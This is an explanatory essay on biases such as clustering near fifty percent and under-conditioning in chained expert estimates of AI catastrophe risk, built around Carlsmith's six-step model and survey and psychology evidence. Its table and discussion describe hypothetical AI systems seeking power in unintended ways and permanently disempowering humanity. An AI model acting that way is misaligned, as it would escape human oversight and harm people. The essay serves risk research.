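# Response biases in expert estimates of multi-step AI risk

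## Estimating AI risk as a chain of steps

Estimates of the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe rest mostly on expert judgement, since there are no past cases to count. An analyst can ask experts for a direct estimate, which is a single probability for the whole outcome, or a chained estimate. A chained estimate starts from a list of steps that must all occur for the catastrophe to happen by a particular route. The expert gives a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities.

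Critics suspect two errors in the probabilities that are multiplied together. Unsure respondents may drift towards fifty percent. Respondents may also under-condition, which means rating a later step without fully supposing that the earlier steps have happened. Both errors affect the total, but whether they make it too high or too low is an open question, because the same error can lower one estimate and raise another.

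### Probabilities, odds and the chain rule

The probabilities in these estimates are subjective, meaning they express how strongly a person believes something. A common way to interpret them is as betting odds. Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% should be indifferent between taking and refusing a bet that wins $20 if it rains and loses $80 if it stays dry.

A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the supposition that certain other events have happened. The chain rule builds the probability of several events together out of conditional ones:

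P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This holds for any three events, however closely one depends on another, and it extends to any number of them.

Suppose a traveller needs two trains to reach a meeting on time. She gives the first train an 80% chance of being on time. If it is, she has a 90% chance of making her connection, and if she makes it, the second train has a 90% chance of arriving on time. Her chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%. Now suppose that if the first train is late, she has only a 10% chance of making the connection. Her overall chance of connecting is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If she uses that 74% in place of the 90% for the connection, her estimate for all three steps drops to about 53%. She has then counted the risk of a late first train twice, once in its own step and again in the connection step, which is a simple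 case of under-conditioning.

A probability can also be written as odds or log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 20% to odds of 1/4. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, 80% becomes 1.39, 50% becomes 0, and 20% becomes −1.39. An observation four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by four, so it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting probability. The same change in probability is a larger change in log-odds near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. A respondent who says 90% when her evidence supports 99% is only nine percentage points too low, but her odds are too low by a factor of eleven.

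### The six-step model

Later reviewers and survey-takers adopted the chain of steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith examines the risk that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. He reasons that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system whose objectives differ from what its makers intended would have a reason to gain and keep power.

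Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to foresee what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. The table lists his six steps in plain words, with his 2021 probability for each and the running product.

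| Step | What happens by 2070, supposing the steps above it have happened | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
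| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% at the first step came from his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not argue for at length, and he invited readers to substitute their own. At the second step, he left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised programs do the useful work and planning agents turn out not to be needed. He found the third step hard to think about. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but the step depends only on whether a system behaves well in the conditions it actually meets, and whether a bad one would still look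 good enough to release.

His estimate for the fourth step is conditional on the earlier ones. He wrote that supposing the second and third steps made a serious failure much more likely, because people in that world are probably building unsafe systems that are tempting to use. His estimate for the fifth step drops back to 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the loss of all human control. He admitted that he had not thought much about the sixth.

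Four of the six answers lie within fifteen points of fifty percent. This could reflect a bias toward the middle of the scale or the respondent's real uncertainty, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5% and asked readers to treat it as very tentative. When he tried low-end and high-end figures for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Moderate disagreement about each step is enough to cover that range. The geometric mean of the six answers (the sixth root of their product) is 46% for a total of 1%, 61% for his own total, and 86% for a total of 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

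Carlsmith has since moved away from these figures. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, but gave no new numbers for the separate steps. He repeated "greater than 10%" when he announced a shorter version of his report for an Oxford University Press volume. In a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, with no 2070 deadline.

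### Three worries about the method

Before giving his numbers, Carlsmith listed three ways a chain like this could mislead. One is that people may struggle to imagine how their views would change if the earlier steps were true, and so may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. By the fifth step, a respondent has to picture a world in which APS systems exist, companies badly want them, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who slips back into thinking about today's world will give the wrong answer, probably one that is too low.

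He also worried that the overall estimate might depend on how many steps the author happens to list. If people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, every extra step lowers the estimate, even when that step is close to certain.

The remaining worry is about the model itself, so it would apply even to a perfect respondent. The conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith accepted this point and treated his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. He thought the routes outside the chain added perhaps another percentage point or two.

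He did not conclude that forecasters should stop multiplying probabilities. An argument compressed into very few steps, or a direct estimate with none, can hide how many separate things must happen before the catastrophe does. A respondent asked only for the total probability may picture one vivid story and not notice that it has six parts. He added that bias in one method does not show that another is better, and that some outcomes do require many conditions.

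As a partial check, he redid the estimate in three steps. He kept 65% for the first, gave 35% to the difficulty of building safe systems, and gave 20% to the disempowerment of humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, again about 5%. He also estimated the probability that things go well, which came to about 95%. This agreement is weak reassurance, because he had deliberately tried to keep his answers consistent across the versions and conceded that he was by then used to thinking in six steps. The totals are also slightly inconsistent. The three-step version no longer requires strong incentives, so its total should be at least as high as the six-step total of 5.1%, but it is slightly lower. The gap is well within the noise he had already acknowledged, but it shows how hard it is to keep conditional probabilities consistent by judgement alone.

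### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith referred his readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for the suspicion that chained estimates can mislead. Yudkowsky named the problem the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes it as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. The fallacy lies in the errors that make the number small, although the description, read literally, covers every low chained estimate, including sound ones.

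The first error is to multiply absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule tend to update too little, because supposing that a surprising event has happened moves them less than seeing it happen would. Another error is to overlook alternative routes to the outcome and so list stages it does not need. The last is to habitually give middling probabilities, which lets an author drive the estimate for any outcome towards zero by adding stages. Yudkowsky notes that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do this.

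Yudkowsky's example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the election forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a probability of 50%, for a total of about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote in early 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74%. To match the markets, Silver would have needed to give one remaining stage about 90% and the other about 80%, which would have sounded reckless the previous summer.

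The case illustrates the errors well but proves little about how common they are, because Yudkowsky picked it after the surprise. The markets in 2016 also reflected months of news as well as the fact that Trump had passed four stages. Yudkowsky conceded that a low probability in 2015 might have been reasonable.

People still dispute whether chained estimates mislead in general. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended the method after Yudkowsky attacked one of Kaufman's own chained estimates, though he agreed that it is really hard to imagine several earlier steps as if one had seen them happen. AI-risk writers still make Yudkowsky's criticism. Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, has since applied it to a blogger's five-step estimate of 2.6%.

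Silver and Carlsmith each answered their own questions, and an author who knows about these errors can at least try to correct for them, but many survey respondents may never have heard of them. In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow asked people interested in AI risk for a probability at each step of a chain modelled on Carlsmith's. Erik Jenner objected in a comment on the results. He thought a single careful person might manage such a model after spending a lot of time on the probabilities. But he expected that in a survey of many people, a sizable fraction would very likely answer close to 50% "because anything else feels overconfident", or would not condition enough on the earlier steps, even when the question told them to.

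Jenner's comment is a prediction about how people respond, and it needs evidence from psychology and from the surveys themselves. He did not point to particular answers that showed either error. He also did not mean to criticize the respondents, since he thinks such questions are hard for anyone to answer well. He strongly guessed that the same kind of survey would produce a far higher total if it used a disjunctive model, in which any of several events would be enough for catastrophe. He wrote that this result would be just as bad and probably an overestimate, so he was not simply arguing for higher estimates.

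## Why answers gather near fifty percent

Survey researchers knew of a pattern like the one Jenner predicted well before anyone ran a chained survey about AI. When researchers ask people to write in a probability, far more write exactly 50 than one would expect from the number who give nearby answers. Researchers call this spike the fifty-fifty blip. Answers can also drift towards the middle of the scale without forming a spike.

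At least four processes could make answers gather near fifty percent. A respondent may write 50 to mean that she has no idea, which is called a fifty-fifty response. She may hold a firm view but tone it down because an extreme number feels rash. She may make random mistakes, which pull a group's average towards the middle of a scale that ends at 0 and 100. Or she may start from 50 and adjust too little. The last three processes produce shrinkage towards fifty, in which reported probabilities are closer to fifty percent than the evidence warrants.

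The table imagines a group of respondents whose evidence supports 90%. Any of the four processes can bring their average down to about 80%.

| Process | What the respondents answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty-fifty response | A quarter write 50 to mean "no idea" and the rest write 90 | 80% | 90% |
| Reluctance to be extreme | Everyone stops at 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Random error | A third write 90, a third have odds nine times too high (99%), and a third have odds nine times too low (50%) | 80% | 90% |
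| Anchoring on 50 | Everyone starts at 50 and moves three-quarters of the way to 90 | 80% | 80% |

An analyst cannot tell these groups apart from the mean alone, but the full set of answers helps. Random error puts some answers above 90 and some below it, while fifty-fifty responses pile up at 50. Asking the same people again would also help, because random errors should change each time. Reluctance and anchoring produce identical answers in this example, so only an experiment could separate them. Anchored answers should move if respondents start from a different number, and reluctant respondents should give bolder answers if the survey is anonymous or pays for accuracy.

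### The fifty-fifty response

People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean "who knows?". Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the spike in answers at 50% to this phrase. They started from surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, where the spike looked out of place. In two studies they compared open-ended questions, where respondents supply their own number, with a scale that displays the possible answers. The spike disappeared when respondents saw the scale. Someone who had judged the chance to be one half would have no reason to change her answer on seeing a scale, so this is good evidence that many of the 50s were not judgements of one half.

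In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) studied what makes people answer 50 more often, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. Respondents gave that answer more often when asked about one person's risk than when asked what percentage of a population would be harmed. They also gave it more often for events they felt less able to control. Children, less educated adults and people who were worse with numbers gave it most. Questions about AI catastrophe resemble the ones people answered with 50 more often, since they concern a single future that few respondents feel able to control. But the people who answer such questions tend to be well educated and good with numbers.

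A more direct approach is to ask people what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether the answer was a good estimate. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to explain that they had no idea or that no one could know the chances. Respondents who gave these explanations also gave less informative probabilities, which were less closely related to their current health.

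The same two researchers later measured how much the response format matters. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), 5,366 Dutch adults answered eighteen questions, mostly about health. Each person randomly received a blank to fill in, a line from 0% to 100% to click on, or a line with a magnifier that opened around the click. With the blank, 31% of answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, compared with 5% with the plain line. The share of 50s alone was ten percentage points lower with the plain line.

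Much of that fall came from how the computer recorded answers. It stored clicks on the line to two decimal places, so a respondent who aimed at 50 might have landed on 49.83. After the researchers rounded all answers to whole numbers, the drop in 50s was only four points. Even that figure may slightly overstate it, since a click can miss by a whole point.

Respondents were consistent across questions in their use of 50, with a reliability of about 0.84, where 1 means perfect consistency. A person who writes 50 at one step of a chain is therefore likely to write it at others.

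The line reduced the number of 50s but did not systematically change the average answers. An earlier paper, *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002), suggests a reason. It compared answers to the same questions in both formats and suggested that people who write 50 in a blank to mean "no idea" may click almost anywhere on a line. If their clicks spread evenly from 0 to 100, their average is still 50, so a line can remove the spike at 50 without reducing these answers' effect on the mean.

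Some answers of 50 are meaningful. Gouret (2017), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, checked 50s against respondents' other answers in a survey that asked Americans between 1999 and 2001 to imagine $1,000 in a mutual fund. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest values the investment might have a year later, and then the percent chance that it would exceed certain amounts. Someone who gave a range of $600 to $1,100 was then asked for the chance of exceeding $500. That range implies an answer close to 100%, so an answer of 50 would contradict it.

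Gouret classed an answer as uninformative only if the contradiction was large. By this test, at least 65% of the 50s were uninformative, but at least 30% of the uninformative answers were numbers other than 50. Deleting every 50 might therefore remove some real judgements and would leave many uninformative answers in the data. The shares may not carry over from stock returns to other topics, but the method catches uninformative answers that a search for spikes would miss.

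### Reluctance to give extreme answers

Jenner's own explanation was that people avoid numbers far from 50% because such numbers feel overconfident. A respondent like this has a view and may think a step almost certain, with evidence that supports 95%, but still write 75%.

Experts may answer near 50% for fear of being visibly wrong. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, and *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes every other probability for a single event as something of a hedge. The article also warns that experts may expect decision-makers to reward waffling over candour, which would move answers towards the middle, or to reward bravado, which would move them towards the ends.

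There is less evidence for a general reluctance to give extreme probabilities than one might expect. The Dutch respondents were willing to write 0%. After rounding, the share of zeros was nine percentage points higher with the blank than with the plain line, so at least 9% of the open-ended answers were zeros. Some of these may have been as loosely meant as the 50s, with 0 standing for "surely not". The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from foreign-policy experts for many years and concluded that they were generally overconfident, because events they confidently predicted often failed to happen. Weather forecasters do better. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

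People may still be reluctant to give extreme probabilities on particular subjects. Someone who readily writes 0% for her chance of catching flu may hesitate to write 99% for a claim about the future of humanity. A survey could test for this by including a few steps that are almost certain on any view. If respondents gave those steps 85%, they would be showing reluctance or some other form of shrinkage toward 50%, since the difficulty of the subject could not plausibly explain their answers.

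### Random error and unsure reasoning

Random mistakes do not cancel out near the end of a scale. In the table above, respondents whose odds are nine times too high overshoot by nine percentage points, while those whose odds are nine times too low fall short by forty. If the evidence had supported 50%, the same two errors would have given 90% and 10%, which average 50%.

In 1994 the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error can make the same judgements look both too cautious and too confident. Suppose a forecaster rates 200 events, half with a true chance of 90% and half with a true chance of 10%. She mixes up one event in ten, writing 10% for a likely event or 90% for an unlikely one. Her average answer for the likely events is 82%, which looks too cautious. But one in ten of the events she rated at 90% is really unlikely, so only 82% of that group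 will happen, and she also looks overconfident.

Tetlock's result is weaker evidence against shrinkage than it first appears, because he measured how often events happened when experts had stated high confidence. A group of forecasters can look overconfident by that measure even if their average answer for likely events is too low. Nobody can make either comparison for AI catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to compare the answers with.

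The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found a related pattern in work published in 2023. In experiments on risky choices and belief updating, and in forecasts of economic variables, they asked people how sure they were of their decisions and answers. Less certain people gave answers that varied less with the true probabilities and stayed closer to an intermediate value. Making a problem more complex had a similar effect. Random error alone can leave the median unchanged, as in the table, but this kind of compression moves it. Compression also doesn't have to produce a spike, since an unsure person may write 60 or 65.

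If this carries over to AI risk, compression should be worst at the steps respondents find hardest to reason about, which may well be the later ones because they describe a world unlike the present. But the later steps may also be truly uncertain, so answers near fifty percent there would be weak evidence of compression. Researchers could test for it by asking respondents how confident they are in each probability, then checking whether the less confident ones gave answers closest to fifty percent.

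### Anchoring on a starting number

In psychology, "anchoring" is the influence of a number that a person has considered before making an estimate, though people sometimes use the word for any pull towards fifty percent. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

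Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Another explanation is that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. The effect has appeared in many settings, although a few studies that chose the number in an openly random way, such as by rolling a die, failed to reproduce it.

An open-ended question about AI risk does not display the number 50, so any anchor at 50 must come from the respondents. They might reason that a step will either happen or not, and start from even chances. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that people who generate their own starting number tend to adjust only until they reach a value they find acceptable. A respondent who starts at 50% and would accept anything from 70% to 95% would stop at 70%. One who has no idea would accept any value, so she would stay at 50%. Her answer would be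 the same whether it came from anchoring or was a fifty-fifty response, and only her reasoning would differ.

The evidence that 50% works as a starting point is indirect. An experimenter could test it by asking half the respondents whether a step's probability is above or below 10%, and the other half whether it is above or below 90%, before asking everyone for an estimate. In a chained survey, the number a respondent has just typed for the previous step may also act as an anchor. If so, each person's answers would cluster around their first number, which need not be 50%.

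### Whether experts do it too

Most of these studies used members of the public. The link with education and numeracy gives some reason to expect fewer fifty-fifty responses from experts, but no reason to expect none. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues evidently thought experts were also prone to the problem, because they devised statistical corrections for excess 50s and applied them to the judgements of specialists in groundwater pollution and in bioremediation (using living organisms to clean up contamination). However, these corrections estimate the excess from the pattern of answers, so they cannot establish what any one specialist meant.

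*Expert judgments of pandemic influenza risks* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 19 medical experts and 17 experts from related fields, including technology, conducted in October 2005 before a meeting about avian flu. The survey asked for the probability that the H5N1 virus would begin to spread efficiently between humans within three years, and the medical experts' median was about 15%. A second question had the form of a later step in a chain. It asked whether adequate vaccines or antiviral drugs would be available if the virus did spread, and the medical experts saw almost no chance of this.

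The non-medical experts gave much higher probabilities for the spread of the virus. *Communicating Uncertainty* suggests that they had probably noticed the health experts' worry and assumed the probability must be high. But they also gave much higher probabilities for effective vaccines and drugs, which worry alone would not explain. If the true chances were low, people who knew less about the subject and gave answers nearer fifty percent would overestimate both. The non-medical experts may also simply not have known how long vaccines take to produce, and 17 respondents are too few to tell which explanation is right. The comparison does suggest that expertise in a neighbouring field is a poor substitute for knowledge of the subject. This is a concern for chained AI estimates, because their steps range from engineering to economics and politics.

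*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports another experiment, on how people read an expert's forecast. It analysed 1,202 responses from an online panel in the United States and Canada. Participants read an invented intelligence report on 1,000 displaced civilians, in which an analyst gave the chance that half of them would survive, or would die. Some saw the forecast as a word, some as a range, and some as both. They all also saw a NATO table of probability words, in which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. They then used a slider to mark the probability they thought the analyst had in mind.

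No participant should have chosen 50, because it lies outside both ranges. Yet of the 902 people who saw the full table, about one in six set the slider within a point of it. They were concentrated in the group that read only the word, where the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or very near 50%. The slider started at 0, so these people had moved it to the middle. The phrase "half of these civilians" might have made some people think of 50, but everyone read that phrase, so it cannot explain why the word-only group did worse.

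Mandel and Irwin then removed everyone who had answered within a point of 50. The medians for both words moved into the correct ranges, so the fifty-fifty responses had caused most of the collapse. They had not caused all of it, because the remaining answers in the word-only group were still closer to the middle than those of people who had read only the range. The word-only group averaged 12 points from 50 and the range-only group 17, counting distance in the wrong direction as negative.

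Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities that the analyst might have meant. Someone who says 50 because she is very unsure should give a wide range, but in the word-only group, a quarter of those who answered 50 gave the same number for both ends, compared with under 4% of the others. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people struggle to connect words with numbers. They were no worse at arithmetic than the rest. That differs from the earlier finding about numeracy, though interpreting someone else's words is a different task from estimating a risk.

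The participants were not experts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often specialists answer 50. But it shows that people can give this answer even just after being given the correct range, and that numerical wording makes it much rarer.

### How the response format moves answers

The format of a question can also move answers far from fifty percent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute asked the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", and the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For human extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

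Besides changing the format, the institute's follow-up showed people ten examples of known probabilities before they answered. These included a coin toss at 1 in 2, a lifetime risk of death by lightning of 1 in 300,000, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Both medians were slightly below that last figure. People may have used the examples as a reference and judged extinction to be a little less likely than the rarest one. Or the format itself may have mattered, since people usually see "1 in X" used for lotteries and other long shots. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to show one group the same examples in percentages, and ask another group for 1-in-X answers after showing them only everyday examples.

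Health researchers have had a similar difficulty with a printed scale that enlarges the stretch between 0% and 1%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman recount that it reduced the number of answers of 50%, but critics objected that it drew answers towards low probabilities. A later version started with an ordinary line and showed the enlarged stretch only to people who had answered between 0% and 1%. This version produced fewer answers of 0%, and its answers predicted people's attitudes and behaviour better.

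The follow-up raises a doubt about surveys of AI researchers, which usually ask for percentages. One of the largest, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, is run by the research group AI Impacts and had 2,778 participants in 2023. Of these, 1,321 typed a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

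AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think that these researchers did not mean a tiny number. Someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny probabilities. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher probabilities, though one might expect them to give lower ones if people's settled views were tiny numbers. As far as AI Impacts knew, only one study had found the effect.

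The point about whole numbers deals with rounding, but not with the possibility that a percentage format makes people think only of numbers between 1 and 99. The point about reflection is also inconclusive, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Still, AI Impacts is right that a large difference between two formats does not show which is more accurate, and the 1-in-30-million figure could be the distorted one.

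Researchers who had given the subject little or very little thought gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction, the same as the whole group. If having no idea usually led people to write 50, their median should have been higher. A minority could still have written 50, because if one respondent in ten wrote 50 instead of 5, the mean would rise by 4.5 percentage points but the median would hardly move. People who avoid 50 for extinction might also still write it for a single step. Most people already think extinction is unlikely, but they may have no such sense about whether a trillion-dollar AI failure would get worse.

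*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at Harvard in March 2026 of the audience of a talk by Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. The survey asked almost the same question, with seven fixed ranges to choose from, running from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%". The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was this middle range, and the mean was 50.5%.

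Differences other than the format explain most of the gap between 5% and 50%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares list all of these differences, along with the ranges.

The ranges could nonetheless have raised the average. A printed scale of numbers discourages people from answering with the phrase "fifty-fifty", but an option labelled as a coin flip still lets them give that answer. The options are also symmetrical, so answers ticked at random would average 50%. Kestin and Soares count every answer of "Under 5%" as 2.5%, so someone who believed the risk to be 1 in 30 million would be counted as giving a probability 750,000 times higher than her own.

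## Why respondents fail to condition on earlier steps

A respondent who feels no pull towards 50% can still fail to condition fully on earlier steps, by answering a later step as if it were about today's world. This error is harder to spot than a cluster of 50% answers because the estimates can take any value and can be too high or too low.

### What a conditional question requires

To answer a conditional question, a respondent has to suppose that the earlier steps have happened, work out what else would probably be true in that case, and then judge how likely the next step is. Working out what else would be true is the easiest part to leave out.

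An artificial example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the objectives their makers intended) is hard. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. In either case, the steps are independent, so one step happening doesn't change the probability of the others.

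Taken alone, every step has a probability of 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. A respondent who ignores the conditions writes 50% six times, and the product is 1.6%.

A respondent who conditions properly gives different answers from the second step on. The first step is nine times as likely in the hard world, so assuming it happens raises the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 90%. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Assuming the second step too raises the odds of a hard world to 81 to 1, which makes the third step 89% likely. From the fourth step on, the hard world is almost certain, so the answer is 90% to the nearest point. The product of the six answers is 26.6%, seventeen times the first respondent's total.

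Partial conditioning also makes the total too low. A respondent who moves only halfway from 50% to each correct answer writes 50%, 66%, and then about 70% four times. Each number looks reasonable, but their product is 7.9%, less than a third of the correct total.

A careful respondent can also go wrong by misreading the question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe two readings of a question about the risk of AI catastrophe given some earlier event. On the all-else-equal reading, the respondent considers only how much the event itself would raise or lower the risk. On the all-things-considered reading, she also considers what the event would reveal about the world. For example, new AI regulation might itself reduce the risk, but governments are more likely to pass it if AI has become alarming.

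The chain rule requires the all-things-considered answer. In the two-world example, no step causes any other, so a respondent who took the all-else-equal reading would write 50% at every step. Her answers would be correct under that reading, but they would multiply to 1.6%.

### Evidence that people move too little

The classic evidence comes from experiments with two bags of poker chips, which the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mainly red bag at around 70%, but it is about 97%.

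Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so four more reds than blues should bring the odds to about 30 to 1. A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%, so people who gave that answer had revised their log-odds by a quarter of the correct amount. Edwards called this pattern conservatism, because people revised their opinions in the right direction but not far enough.

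People can also miss what several pieces of evidence have in common. In an experiment that the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann published in 2019, participants estimated an unknown number from four reports. One report gave the reading of computer A, and each of the others averaged A's reading with that of a different computer. Suppose A reads 100 and the other three computers each read 40. The reports are then 100, 70, 70 and 70, which average 77.5, although the four readings average 55. Many participants averaged the reports and so counted A's reading several times. Most could do the arithmetic needed to avoid this error, and they improved a good deal when the researchers drew their attention to the shared reading.

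This error, called correlation neglect, made people react too strongly to repeated evidence, whereas under-conditioning makes them react too weakly to earlier steps. Both errors can come from overlooking a common source. In the two-world example, that source is the difficulty of alignment, and a respondent who overlooks it treats the six steps as independent. The experiment is only indirect evidence about chained estimates because its participants did not judge a sequence of events.

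Edwards's participants had seen the chips, while a respondent in a chained survey can only suppose that the earlier steps happened. Yudkowsky's suspicion that supposing an event changes people's estimates less than seeing it has some experimental support. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) asked 60 Princeton students about swing states in the 1992 US presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won a certain state, then estimated the probability of the same result in another. A second group only supposed the first result, and a third heard nothing about the first state.

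Students who had learned the first result gave the second an average probability of 64%. Those who only supposed the first result gave 53%, barely above the 51% from students who had heard nothing. Clinton's results matched in 60% of the pairs, so the students who had learned the first result adjusted slightly too much. Forecasts from those who supposed it were about as accurate, by a standard measure, as answering 50% every time. Each group had only 20 students. They were too young to remember the election, so experts judging their own subject may do better.

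A larger experiment found a smaller gap. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) gave 450 people in Britain a version of the bag task with coloured balls. Some saw the ball before judging which bag it came from, and others said what they would believe if it were a certain colour. On a scale where 0 is no shift and 1 is the correct shift in log-odds, responsiveness was 0.76 for people who saw the ball and 0.63 for those who imagined it. The average error was 7.2 percentage points in the first group and 11.2 in the second.

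A third group judged both possible colours side by side before seeing the ball. This removed the extra error only when the two bags were mirror images of each other. Aina and colleagues also asked 38 academic economists to predict how this group would compare with people who saw the ball. Only one expected it to do worse, which suggests that even people who study beliefs underestimate how hard hypothetical questions are.

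The table applies these results to the two-world example. The election row assumes that a respondent moves 15% of the way from 50% to each correct answer, because the supposers moved 2 points where the learners moved 13. The rows for chips and imagined balls assume that she discounts the evidence from every step by the same proportion but still adds it up.

| How the respondent treats the earlier steps | Answers to the six steps (%) | Total |
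|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 1.6% |
| Like the students supposing an election result | 50, 55, 56, 56, 56, 56 | 2.7% |
| Moves halfway to each correct answer | 50, 66, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 7.9% |
| Like Edwards's participants with the chips | 50, 61, 70, 77, 82, 85 | 11.4% |
| Like the people imagining a coloured ball | 50, 74, 85, 89, 90, 90 | 22.6% |
| Conditions correctly | 50, 82, 89, 90, 90, 90 | 26.6% |
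| Is certain after one step that alignment is hard | 50, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 29.5% |

Under-conditioning could therefore have a minor effect or destroy nearly the whole estimate, depending on which experiment is the better guide. A question about AI catastrophe seems more like the election task. In the bag tasks, people know exactly how many balls of each colour are in each bag, so they know how strongly a colour should count. Survey respondents have no equivalent figures for a trillion-dollar AI failure. They have to work out for themselves what the failure would imply, as the students had to work out what one state's result implied about another's.

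### Over-reaction to hypotheticals

People do not always adjust their estimates too little. Zhao and colleagues ran two other experiments with decks of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a patch of green or yellow. Students saw every card for about half a second, then drew one face down. Some saw half of the drawn card and judged what was on the other half. The rest made the same judgment after only supposing what the first half showed.

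In the first of these experiments the decks were fairly evenly mixed, so the evidence was weak and correct answers would have averaged about 13 points from 50%. Students who saw half the card averaged 14 points, while those who supposed it averaged 19, which was too far from 50%. The second experiment used more lopsided decks, which made the evidence stronger, and correct answers would have averaged about 30 points from 50%. Students who saw half the card now averaged 23 points, but those who supposed it averaged 18, almost the same as before and now much too close to 50%.

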